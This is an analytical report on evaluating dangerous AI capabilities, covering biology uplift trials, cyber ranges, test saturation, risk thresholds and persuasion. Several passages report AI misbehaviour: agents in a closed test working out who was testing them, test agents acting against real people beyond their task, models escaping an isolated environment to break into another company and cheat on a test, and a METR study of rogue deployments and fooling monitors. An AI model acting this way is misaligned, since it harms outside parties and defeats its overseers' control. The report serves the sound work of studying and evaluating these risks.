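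Under the framework's design, nobody in Group B gets a second day to revise a plan without AI, so evaluators cannot tell how much of any improvement in Group A's plans comes from AI and how much from another day's work. The main criterion could also miss real help, because a model that greatly improves new plans but not existing ones would not meet it. In at least one domain, the effects on new and existing plans went in opposite directions.

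### Old models and unlike attackers

Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. GPT-5 became available during the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in its last week. By the time the results came out, companies had released several stronger models. Anthropic cited such delays when it described the "zone of ambiguity" in its evidence. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

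The control group's results in a trial should remain useful for longer than the AI group's, because novices' performance with only the internet will probably change more slowly than their performance with AI. Evaluators could therefore give a new group of novices the same tasks with a newer model and compare the results with the 2025 control group's. That would be cheaper than a whole new trial but less reliable, since the two groups would differ in more than their access to AI.

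Volunteers also differ from attackers in ways that could make the estimates too high or too low. The participants in the laboratory trial received hourly pay, could not study outside the sessions and had eight weeks. A determined attacker might work for a year or find an experienced partner. But the organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to hide their work from the police. Participants also did each task separately instead of using the product of one in the next, and some tasks were simpler than the real work.

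A page describing an imaginary attacker, like the one Gupta and colleagues gave their participants, may help volunteers choose realistic goals, but it cannot make them as persistent as a real attacker. Records of real misuse could fill part of this gap. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such cases show that some people try to use AI for biological misuse, but not how far they would have got with or without it.

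Another objection is that evaluators have studied the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI will make experts dangerous before novices, so trials concerned with the worst outcomes should recruit experts. This is convincing for new weapons. CSIS describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 of the designs and found that 16 worked. This took expert staff, specially trained models and extensive laboratory testing, which novices lack. Novices still matter for known weapons because there are many more of them, so even a small chance of success for each could add up.

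### The dispute over hands-on skill

Experts still disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) use examples of models' advice to argue that AI can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) accepts that AI gives non-experts easier access to information but still counts limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill among the significant barriers. Examples of good advice cannot settle the central question of whether it can replace practice.

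The laboratory trial gives each side some support. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people normally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group grew cells without one, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. This fits Anthropic's pilot and suggests that experts had overestimated at least one hands-on barrier. But almost no one completed all three core tasks, so novices are still far from working like trained virologists.

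Some of those failures came from bad AI advice rather than a lack of manual skill. In the DNA assembly task, many people went wrong before they began the physical work, because the AI suggested the wrong sequences or materials and they couldn't tell. A more accurate model could prevent these errors even if people's manual skills stayed the same. There are already signs of this in the computer-based study, where novices scored 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without it on ABC-Bench's related Fragment Design task.

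The evidence on whether people benefit from using AI more is mixed. UK AISI says that in its laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between AI use and success at growing cells. Neither finding shows whether using the model more would help, because people who ask more questions may also be more persistent, or may be struggling more with the task.

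Repeating the 2025 trial with a more accurate model could help distinguish these explanations. If bad advice was the main problem, many more participants should complete the DNA assembly task. If they get correct advice and still fail at the same physical steps, hands-on skill is much more likely to be the bottleneck. Evaluators would need to record where each participant gets stuck, because the final success rate could stay near 5% in both cases.

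## Adding and retiring tests

Evaluators of biological risk turned to laboratory trials once they could no longer learn much from high quiz scores about what an attacker could do. Evaluators in other fields also keep changing their test suites. They may discover that people already misuse a model in a way no test covers, or that every new model passes their existing tests. Experts may find an ability nobody thought to test for. Sometimes evaluators study a threat more closely and decide to devote fewer resources to it.

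### Coverage and range of difficulty

A suite's coverage is the set of scenarios and steps that have tests. A ransomware suite that tests whether a model can write malicious code and move through a network, but not whether it can get into the network, has a gap in its coverage. The variety of tasks within each step also matters because a new model may suddenly improve at one type and not the others, as Gekker and colleagues point out. No suite can include every type. Small details such as code style can also change a model's success rate, so it is hard to say how many similar tasks a model must fail before evaluators can assume it would fail the rest.

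A test set's range of difficulty is the spread between its easiest and hardest tasks. UK AISI has a set of 96 narrow cyber tasks, each testing a specific skill in a small, self-contained system. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 of them, at four difficulty levels, to compare open-weight and closed models.

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
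|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The easy tasks help distinguish weak models from each other, and the hard tasks help distinguish strong ones. There are only eight expert tasks, so any comparison between the best models relies on few results.

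Evaluators on a fixed budget have to choose between many cheap tests and a few good ones. Gekker and colleagues warn against both extremes, because one excellent test rarely supports a conclusion, and neither do many poor ones. Evaluators can learn more from the same budget by adapting the suite to each model, for example by giving harder tasks to a model that does well. But two models may then take different tests, which makes their results harder to compare.

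### Misuse that no test covered

Most work on misuse has focused on cybersecurity and biology. But in September 2026, Anthropic's threat intelligence team reported that people had used AI models to conduct surveillance and develop conventional weapons. The company's Frontier Red Team built new tests to complement these findings and published the results in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026).

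Three of the tests concern intelligence targeting, or finding out who and where people are. The models had to link the same person's social media accounts and sort those people into categories of interest, estimate where a photograph was taken, and estimate where someone lived from a week of their posts. In the other three tests, the models wrote software for a simulated drone that had to reach a target, drop a payload on a target, or navigate with unreliable GPS.

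The table shows some of the results. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the others are Anthropic's.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating photographs, median error | 37 km | 47 km | 181 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Locating people from posts, median error | 20 km | 21 km | 22 km | 31 km | 26 km |
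| Reaching a target, easiest setting | 70% | 53% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Reaching a target, all nine settings | 13% | 10% | 20% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Dropping a load within 5 m, still target | 92% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 92% | 83% |
| Dropping a load within 5 m, hardest setting | 4% | 7% | 28% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

To judge how well the models locate photographs, Anthropic compared them with players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people work out where a street scene is. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km, about four times that of Mythos Preview. The comparison is approximate, because the players saw different images and could look and move around in each scene, while the models had a single photograph and no search tools. Anthropic believes the best models are approaching superhuman ability at this task.

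The ranking of the models depends on the test. Opus 5 was far behind both Mythos models at working out where photographs were taken, but it wrote the best drone software. If the suite had tested only one of these skills, Anthropic would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model needed the most attention.

The models' errors differ about tenfold on the photographs, but on the posts they are all between 20 and 31 km. Anthropic takes the narrow range on the posts as a sign that the underlying abilities are now common, but says that its own privacy restrictions may have held the better models back. It suspects that models would be more accurate, and might differ more, if they had unrestricted web search and were allowed to identify the people concerned. It is cautious about testing this because the test would involve identifying real people.

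Simulation limits what the weapons tests can establish. The graphics are much simpler than a real camera image, and nobody tried the software on a physical drone. But the models worked without internet access or a human partner, so Anthropic treats their scores as a minimum estimate of their ability. No model succeeded at the hardest navigation setting, and none consistently hit targets that were camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys.

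Anthropic uses the simulations to track how fast models improve. It doesn't rely on them to show that the threat is real, because its investigators had already found people using models for this work. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't show how large the threat is. The tests did not measure uplift, and Anthropic expects many groups to remain short of materials and manufacturing equipment.

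If developers wait for observed misuse before adding tests, the tests come late. Anthropic had introduced new filters for weapons-related requests after it discovered the misuse, so the evaluations could only support that decision after it was made.

### When models pass everything

UK AISI has had to replace its cyber tests repeatedly. It started in 2023 by questioning chatbots, then gave agents hacking challenges in which they had to find a hidden flag. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes a similar progression among evaluators generally, from multiple-choice questions to hacking challenges to realistic attack scenarios.

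In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why the institute was moving on from hacking challenges to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers. Most of the challenges used only Linux. An agent could quickly see every machine on the network, had few false leads to follow, and seldom had to account for security monitoring. The challenges also left out work that contestants would find boring, such as mapping an unfamiliar network, although many attackers may get stuck on such work.

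Ghanem gave this talk in February 2025, when no model could yet complete the institute's expert-level tasks. Starting early mattered because good ranges are hard to build, and the people who can build them are usually busy defending real networks. The table shows what happened when models reached the limits of each test.

| Test | What it involves | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow cyber tasks | Separate skills; the longest task takes an expert 12 hours | By May, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time |
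| The Last Ones | 32 steps through a weakly defended company network; about 20 hours for an expert | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version finished 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An attack on a network that includes industrial equipment | Mythos Preview failed in April, but the newer version finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | A small company network with strong security and no planted route | By December, two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run |

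AISI could no longer use the narrow tasks to work out how long a task the best models could handle. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task partly because success rates were too high to measure without it. The limit also keeps results comparable with those of older models.

The ranges showed more clearly whether a model could keep an attack going. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed at Cooling Tower, but because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, the failure revealed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

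Neither of these ranges had active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In April, the institute predicted that such ranges would soon be too easy to separate the strongest models, and it began building better-defended ones. The result was Zero Energy, whose security design the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review. The designers gave the agents an objective and let them work out how to reach it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models found routes the designers had not intentionally included, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

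Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". Gekker and colleagues advise designers to use a suite's estimated shelf life to set a date for its successor. Designers who do this would be prudent to choose an earlier date than the estimate suggests.

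Time and cost are worth recording alongside a model's success rate. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to solve Zero Energy, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The two models have the same success rate, but an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about two and a half times as many attempts using the newer one. In a risk model, that could affect the number of attacks even if each attack's chance of success stayed the same.

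Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company network. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and provided no security staff to respond to an intrusion. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended, and the network had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. The result is strong evidence that the models can plan and carry out a long attack without help, but weaker evidence that they could do so while people were trying to stop them.

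#### What to do with a saturated test

A saturated test can still be useful. UK AISI's narrow tasks, for example, still work for comparing open-weight models with older closed ones. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. The institute considers the same comparison on its ranges weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. When a model stalls halfway through a range, its score doesn't show whether it lacks a particular hacking skill or is just bad at long tasks. The narrow tasks can help evaluators work out which.

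Another option is to remove the tasks that models have mastered. When its older tests of automated research became saturated, Anthropic left problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably out of CoBench. This makes the test harder, but the remaining problems partly reflect that one model's weaknesses. A model with different weaknesses might score higher without being more capable overall.

Evaluators can also test models on newer material. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but the score did not show whether the model could find unknown ones. SecurityWeek reports that in a separate test on more recently disclosed flaws, the model found two previously unknown flaws.

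A test suite with a wide range of difficulty should stay useful for longer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 separate challenges at least once, so that set can measure little further improvement. Scores on FrontierCyber, where models attack real systems, can still rise a lot.

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
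| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These scores also raise a doubt about the difficulty levels. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Either there are too few challenges for a reliable comparison, or the challenges Irregular rates as hard are not always hard for an AI model. If the ratings are wrong, the score of zero at the top level is less reassuring.

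RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that people without any security expertise can now solve all of the harder hacking challenges with an AI agent. Novices using chatbots from August 2025 had found these challenges very difficult, even with eight hours to work on them. RAND expects that evaluations will need to become much more sophisticated to remain relevant. It also points out that such tests omit what defenders gain from the same technology, and harder tests of attack would not fill that gap.

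### Looking without a scenario

Specialists at UK AISI also examine new models without a fixed test. Ghanem describes two ways to do this, which he calls "probing" because "red teaming" has so many meanings. In task-based probing, a specialist picks a difficult hacking task and finds out what it takes for the model to complete it, for instance by giving it hints between steps. An agent that fails alone but succeeds after one small hint is closer to being able to do the task than its score suggests.

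In open-ended probing, the specialist has no set task. They might play an unsophisticated attacker who wants to achieve some effect, ask the model how to do it, and then explore whatever looks interesting in more detail. The institute often has only a short time with a model before release, and models can improve sharply in one area and hardly at all in another. Ghanem therefore wants evaluators to keep some time free for unplanned work.

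This kind of work can identify concerns that deserve a proper test, but it does not measure them. A week without worrying findings is poor evidence of safety, because a different specialist might have asked better questions. The method also relies on scenarios, since someone who plays an attacker starts with a rough threat model.

Evaluators can look beyond their existing threat models by giving agents broad tasks with no obvious connection to an attack. For its 2026 study of AI companies, METR used eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. UK AISI put an agent in a closed-off test environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some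 of the institute's research. This matters for tests that depend on the model not knowing who is testing it.

### Threats that lose priority

In 2024, METR analysed the threat of "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires resources and copies itself outside human control. Afterwards, METR gave less weight to a dedicated capability threshold for this threat.

A threat can remain plausible without needing its own threshold. If any model capable of rogue replication would already have crossed another threshold that triggers the same safeguards, a separate test adds work without changing the decision. The test becomes worthwhile again if a model could plausibly gain this ability before crossing the other threshold. Evaluators can disagree about whether one could, and UK AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for these abilities, in spring 2025.

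METR has since paid more attention to what agents might do inside the companies that develop them. Its first Frontier Risk Report, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises, covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

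This change of setting calls for different tests. An agent that escapes onto the internet has to find money and computers, while one inside an AI company may already have plenty of computing power, so its ability to avoid notice matters more. METR found that agents were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement than at engineering work that is easy to check. It also tested the monitors meant to catch such agents. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning.

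Evaluators may also stop running a test because they already know enough. By early 2025, UK AISI's cyber team was doing fewer controlled trials of targeted phishing and fraud. Ghanem stressed that the team still considered these risks serious, but thought the evidence was good enough and its skills were more useful elsewhere. The team's cyber ranges started with the attacker already inside the network, so they did not measure deception.

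That decision depended on the purpose of the evidence. The existing trials were enough to show that AI can help with phishing, but not how much more a new model would help. When SaferAI later estimated the harm from phishing, for example, it had only hacking scores to use. In early 2026, UK AISI returned to part of the subject with a method for measuring how AI models can assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

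### The test as a place where harm can happen

In 2026, AI models reached real outside systems during cyber tests at several organisations. UK AISI gave its agents internet access because real attackers would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, in a small number of runs, the agents used this access to take sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed.

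Most misuse scenarios involve an attacker who wants to do harm. Here, professionals were running an authorised test, and the model went beyond it. Risk models therefore need to include an agent that causes harm while working on a legitimate task. They also need to add a setting, the test environment, where a model may have hacking tools and no safeguards. This danger arises before anyone has decided whether to release the model, so restrictions on release cannot prevent it.

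The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Before resuming most of its work around the end of September, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. The tighter controls may make some tests less realistic, since an attacker would not have to work under them.

It also has a new test that uses simulations to measure how often models carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A capability suite would not have shown this, because the new test measures what a model does without being told to.

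### Scenarios first or capabilities first

Gekker and colleagues think evaluators should ideally do their threat modelling before they design any tests, so that they know in advance which decision a score will inform, which baseline to compare it with and what result would be alarming. Evaluators who begin by exploring may find that a model is superb at working out where photographs were taken, and only then ask who would gain from this and how much. If they try hundreds of tasks, a few surprising successes are likely to be luck. A realistic cyber range also takes scarce specialists away from defending real networks, which is hard to justify for a test that informs no decision.

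One reason to explore a model's abilities before writing scenarios is that people base scenarios on what they know about human attackers, but AI models gain abilities in a different order from people. An evaluator who waits for a convincing scenario may not look at an ability until someone has misused it. Exploration is also one of the few ways to check whether the list of scenarios is complete, and any argument that a model is unable to cause harm assumes that it is. The Zero Energy designers prescribed no routes, so they learned about ones they had not planned.

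The right balance between targeted tests and open-ended exploration depends on how closely future harm will resemble past harm. Ransomware gangs have left years of records, so an evaluator can write a good scenario and will probably learn more from testing its bottlenecks than from exploring. There are few records of AI agents causing harm on their own initiative, so exploration deserves a larger share of the budget there. In both cases, it makes sense to use exploration to find new scenarios and to base decisions on tests built for them, unless a finding is so serious that waiting for a test would be reckless.

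Anthropic came to its tests of targeting and weapons software a third way, when its investigators looked at what people were doing with the models and found the gap. Ghanem would like to know where real malicious users get stuck, if there were a cheap way to find out, and thinks realistic ranges are probably the best substitute. Companies that run their own models can see some of this in their records of misuse. Evaluators may have no such records for an open-weight model running on somebody else's computer, so they have to rely more on scenarios they imagine and abilities they happen to find.

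## Which capabilities count as dangerous

An evaluator who discovers a new ability, whether through a planned test or by accident, still has to decide whether it is dangerous. The three common ways to decide can give different answers.

### Three definitions

Some people call a capability dangerous if it seems alarming whoever uses it, such as the ability to explain uranium enrichment or write a computer worm. This judgement is quick and needs no threat model, so it can help evaluators choose what to examine next. But it depends on how a skill sounds, which can be a poor guide to the harm it enables. An explanation of enrichment does little for someone without uranium or centrifuges. The ability to run five hundred ransom negotiations at once could help extortionists, but it may not seem alarming because it resembles customer service.

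Others set a level and call a capability dangerous once a model passes it. One biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) asks a model to find which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. OpenAI proposes 50% correct answers as the level of concern. It reasons that errors compound over the steps of an experiment, so a big change in ability is most likely once success at each step is fairly high. GPT-5.5 showed minimal ability at this task. A set level is easy to apply, but its value depends on the reasoning that connects it to harm. Jackson and colleagues found that companies' cyber thresholds typically are not based on specific threat models.

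The third definition, from an August 2026 CSIS analysis, counts a capability as dangerous if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The danger is significant if the capability lets more people cause the harm, or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal. This definition is relational, because whether a capability is dangerous depends on the actor and the circumstances as well as the model.

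Companies can also specify in a threshold who would be using the model. Amazon's cyber threshold, as Jackson and colleagues quote it, concerns helping a moderately skilled attacker with an undergraduate's understanding of the field. Magic's threshold includes reducing an expert's costs tenfold. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what the model can do without specifying an attacker.

### Ladders and gates

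CSIS explains its definition with the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach that point, such as expertise, money, materials and staff. Actors already have some rungs, and AI can add others by supplying information, writing code or working out why an attempt failed. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to achieve, which may have little to do with how bad the outcome is.

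A model's advice barely helps an ordinary person build a nuclear weapon, because it can't supply enriched uranium or specialised facilities. A state with scientists and a civilian nuclear industry is much closer to being able to build one. CSIS cites a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI may lower the remaining knowledge barriers for such states, for example by helping with simulations and procurement.

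The image fits some cases badly. A ladder has one way up, but attackers can often choose between several. Anterola and colleagues point out that there is more than one way to obtain a pathogen, so a risk model that treats this stage as a single barrier underestimates the chance of success. A gate also represents only whether a harm is feasible. A ransomware gang can already carry out attacks, and AI may matter mainly by letting it attack more victims each week. The CSIS definition covers this case because it includes speed and scale.

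### The argument for the relational view

The argument has four premises:

1. A model contributes to severe harm only if some actor completes a path to that harm.
2. A capability adds to the danger only if it weakens a constraint on such a path.
3. Different actors face different constraints.
4. Evaluators can find out which constraints matter to which actors.

The premise that every harm needs an actor still holds if the model itself can be the actor. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. No human attacker told them to do this. When the model is the actor, it already has the skills, so the main constraints left are its permissions and the barriers around it.

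The premise about constraints is true only if "constraint" is defined broadly, because a capability can affect who tries to cause harm as well as who succeeds. Someone who has never considered extortion might attempt it once an AI agent can do most of the work. So lack of interest and fear of getting caught have to count as constraints, although capability tests don't measure them.

There is good evidence that different actors face different constraints. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, it concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had gained access. This ability is very useful to a criminal who has bought a stolen password, but less useful to one who cannot get in or whose target has a good security team.

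The weakest premise is that evaluators can identify the constraints. In biology, experts still disagree about whether novices are stopped by a lack of knowledge or a lack of hands-on skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says it is hard to be confident whether the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Danger still depends on the actor, but evaluators can't reliably classify a model on that basis if they can't tell which constraints matter. A set level may then be the better rule for decisions, even if it doesn't define danger as well.

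### What the relational view implies

The same test score can mean very different things. In a hypothetical example, an attack requires both knowledge and materials, and a model raises an actor's chance of getting the knowledge right from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Situation | Chance of getting materials | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor has no way to get them | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
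| Suppliers check every order | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.6 points |
| Suppliers stop checking | 0.5 | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

A capability can therefore become dangerous even if the model doesn't change. When suppliers stop checking orders, the added chance of success becomes 50 times as large. An evaluator who reported only that AI quadruples the chance of success would miss this, because that ratio is the same with and without the checks. Evaluators need to review old test results whenever a barrier is removed. One such barrier is screening orders for synthetic DNA. CSIS notes that the US government published a screening framework in 2023, and that an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later.

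Better defences can make a capability less dangerous. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to repair flaws in critical infrastructure quickly, so that attackers could not cause severe harm even with a capable model. Using illustrative inputs, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. About 73% of this comes from phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware, where they think defenders already use AI most. If defenders cancelled out all of that harm, $18.25 billion a year from more skilled attackers would remain. A capability may therefore remain dangerous in the hands of organised gangs long after amateurs can no longer do much harm with it.

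Developers can also keep the capability and change who has access to it. Anthropic released one later model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, but only a small number of trusted partners can use it.

Ordinary skills such as persistence and judgment may matter more than specialist ones. GPT-5.5 passed 93% of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 73% for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to persistence. When GPT-5.5 looked for flaws in well-protected real software, it found promising leads but was bad at deciding which to pursue. Anthropic's biology experts described a similar weakness in Mythos Preview, which was good at combining published research but over-engineered its plans and often failed to distinguish feasible ideas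 from infeasible ones.

In both biology and cybersecurity, poor judgement seems to have held the models back more than a lack of specialist knowledge. A model with much better general judgement might therefore be more dangerous in both fields, even if its scores on virology questions and hacking challenges hardly changed. Evaluators who look only for skills that sound alarming would probably miss the increased danger.

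### Marginal and absolute risk

CSIS wants evaluators to measure a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond the tools an actor already has, rather than its absolute risk. The result depends on which tools evaluators include in the comparison, and evaluators currently choose different ones.

| Evaluator | Field | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons | Tools available in 2021 |
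| Anthropic | Biological and chemical weapons | Tools available in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Cyberattacks | No generative AI |
| CAISI, a US government testing centre | Biology | GPT-5 without refusals |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | Earlier GPT models |

Critics object that if evaluators compare each model only with the last one, danger can grow without anyone noticing. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of success, each new model multiplies that chance by 1.2, and a company adds safeguards only if a model multiplies it by more than 1.25. The company never adds safeguards, even though the chance reaches 31% after ten models.

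One response is to keep the baseline fixed. If the company in the example compared every model with the original 5%, the second model would trigger safeguards, because it raises the chance to 7.2%. Comparing a model with current tools is still useful for deciding whether to withhold that particular model. If anyone can download another model that helps attackers just as much, withholding this one will prevent little harm, however high the absolute risk is.

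A fixed baseline becomes harder to measure over time. To compare a model with the tools of 2021, researchers need volunteers who work without AI, but search engines now offer AI answers and many people have learned from chatbots. Eventually every new model may also be far above the baseline, and the comparison would then no longer help a company decide which of two models needs stronger safeguards.

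A company can also compare its models with its rivals'. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that a company's systems add relatively little risk beyond the unavoidable risks from other AI systems. The argument can hold for every company at once. If three companies offer equally dangerous models, each can correctly claim that withdrawing its own would change little, even though withdrawing all three would reduce the harm.

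Anthropic tries to limit this problem. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If the marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. These rules make the argument visible, but they don't cap the absolute risk. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to keeping that risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, argues that being honest about constraints is better than leaving commitments in a policy when the company won't follow them, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

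### Two cyber models in April 2026

Anterola and colleagues compare two models from the same month to show what difference a threshold makes. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having "High" cyber capability under its framework and gave it extra safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 on AISI's simulated company network, but it crossed no threshold because Anthropic's policy had none for cyberattacks.

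Anthropic's February 2026 policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a third for sabotage by AI systems, and a fourth for automated research. Anthropic revised the policy on 2 April, five days before it announced Mythos Preview, and says the revision did not significantly change the substance. It also says the policy was not the reason it decided against making Mythos Preview generally available.

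The scores need correcting, however. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, but the OpenAI system card they cite gives 1 of 10. Their figure for Mythos Preview, 6 of 10, comes from a newer version of the model that AISI tested later.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack, tests reported in April | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
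| Network attack, later tests | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Network attack, according to Anterola and colleagues | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, success per attempt | 67% | 73% |
| Cyber threshold in the company's main framework | Yes | No |
| Access | General, with extra safeguards | Selected partners, for cybersecurity work |

Mythos Preview leads in both rounds of tests, but with ten attempts per model, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

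The comparison also leaves out that Anthropic restricted access to organisations that would use the model for defence, citing the model's cyber skills as the main reason. Anthropic therefore restricted access more than OpenAI did, although only OpenAI had a threshold. OpenAI had also already treated two earlier models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, as "High". And Anthropic did have some formal categories for cyber risk, as Jackson and colleagues note, because its separate Frontier Compliance Framework includes risk tiers for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

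The two models may also have differed in ways that the network test did not measure. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and could exploit them by itself. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 could not produce a working critical-severity exploit for any of the well-protected software OpenAI tested in standard configurations. The companies used different tests, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a difference in ability could explain part of the difference in access.

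The case is therefore weak evidence that a company needs a threshold to act cautiously. A threshold is still valuable because outsiders can then know beforehand what a company has promised to do. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would not have crossed a cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy, so outsiders had to rely on the company's judgement. Anthropic's decision also fits the relational view. The ability to find flaws helps whoever has access first, so Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software before attackers could get it.

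### Persuasion and manipulation

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion. In April, OpenAI removed it from the categories of severe risk that its framework tracks. The company said it would instead address persuasion through measures including its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale.

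The disagreement has continued in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for manipulation, but the company had outside groups test Mythos Preview for it. Meta's framework approaches the subject through fraud. One of its scenarios, which Jackson and colleagues quote, is a model that runs long scams from first contact to moving the money, for much less than criminals would charge for the same service.

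Evaluators could set a level at which persuasion counts as dangerous, measured for example by how many people change their minds after a conversation with a model. On the relational view, they first have to ask what stops a particular actor from causing harm. CSIS argues that AI can already produce propaganda at scale, but that political influence also requires an audience and access to platforms. More persuasive text then adds little for a group without an audience, but it could add much more for a government that controls a television station.

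Scammers are limited by how many conversations they can hold at once, as are ransomware gangs with too many victims to negotiate with. A model that can hold many conversations at once removes that limit, even if it is no more persuasive than a human. Evaluators would need to measure how many conversations a model can sustain, how often victims send money and how much human help the scam still requires. A test of whether a model's political essays change people's minds would reveal almost none of this.

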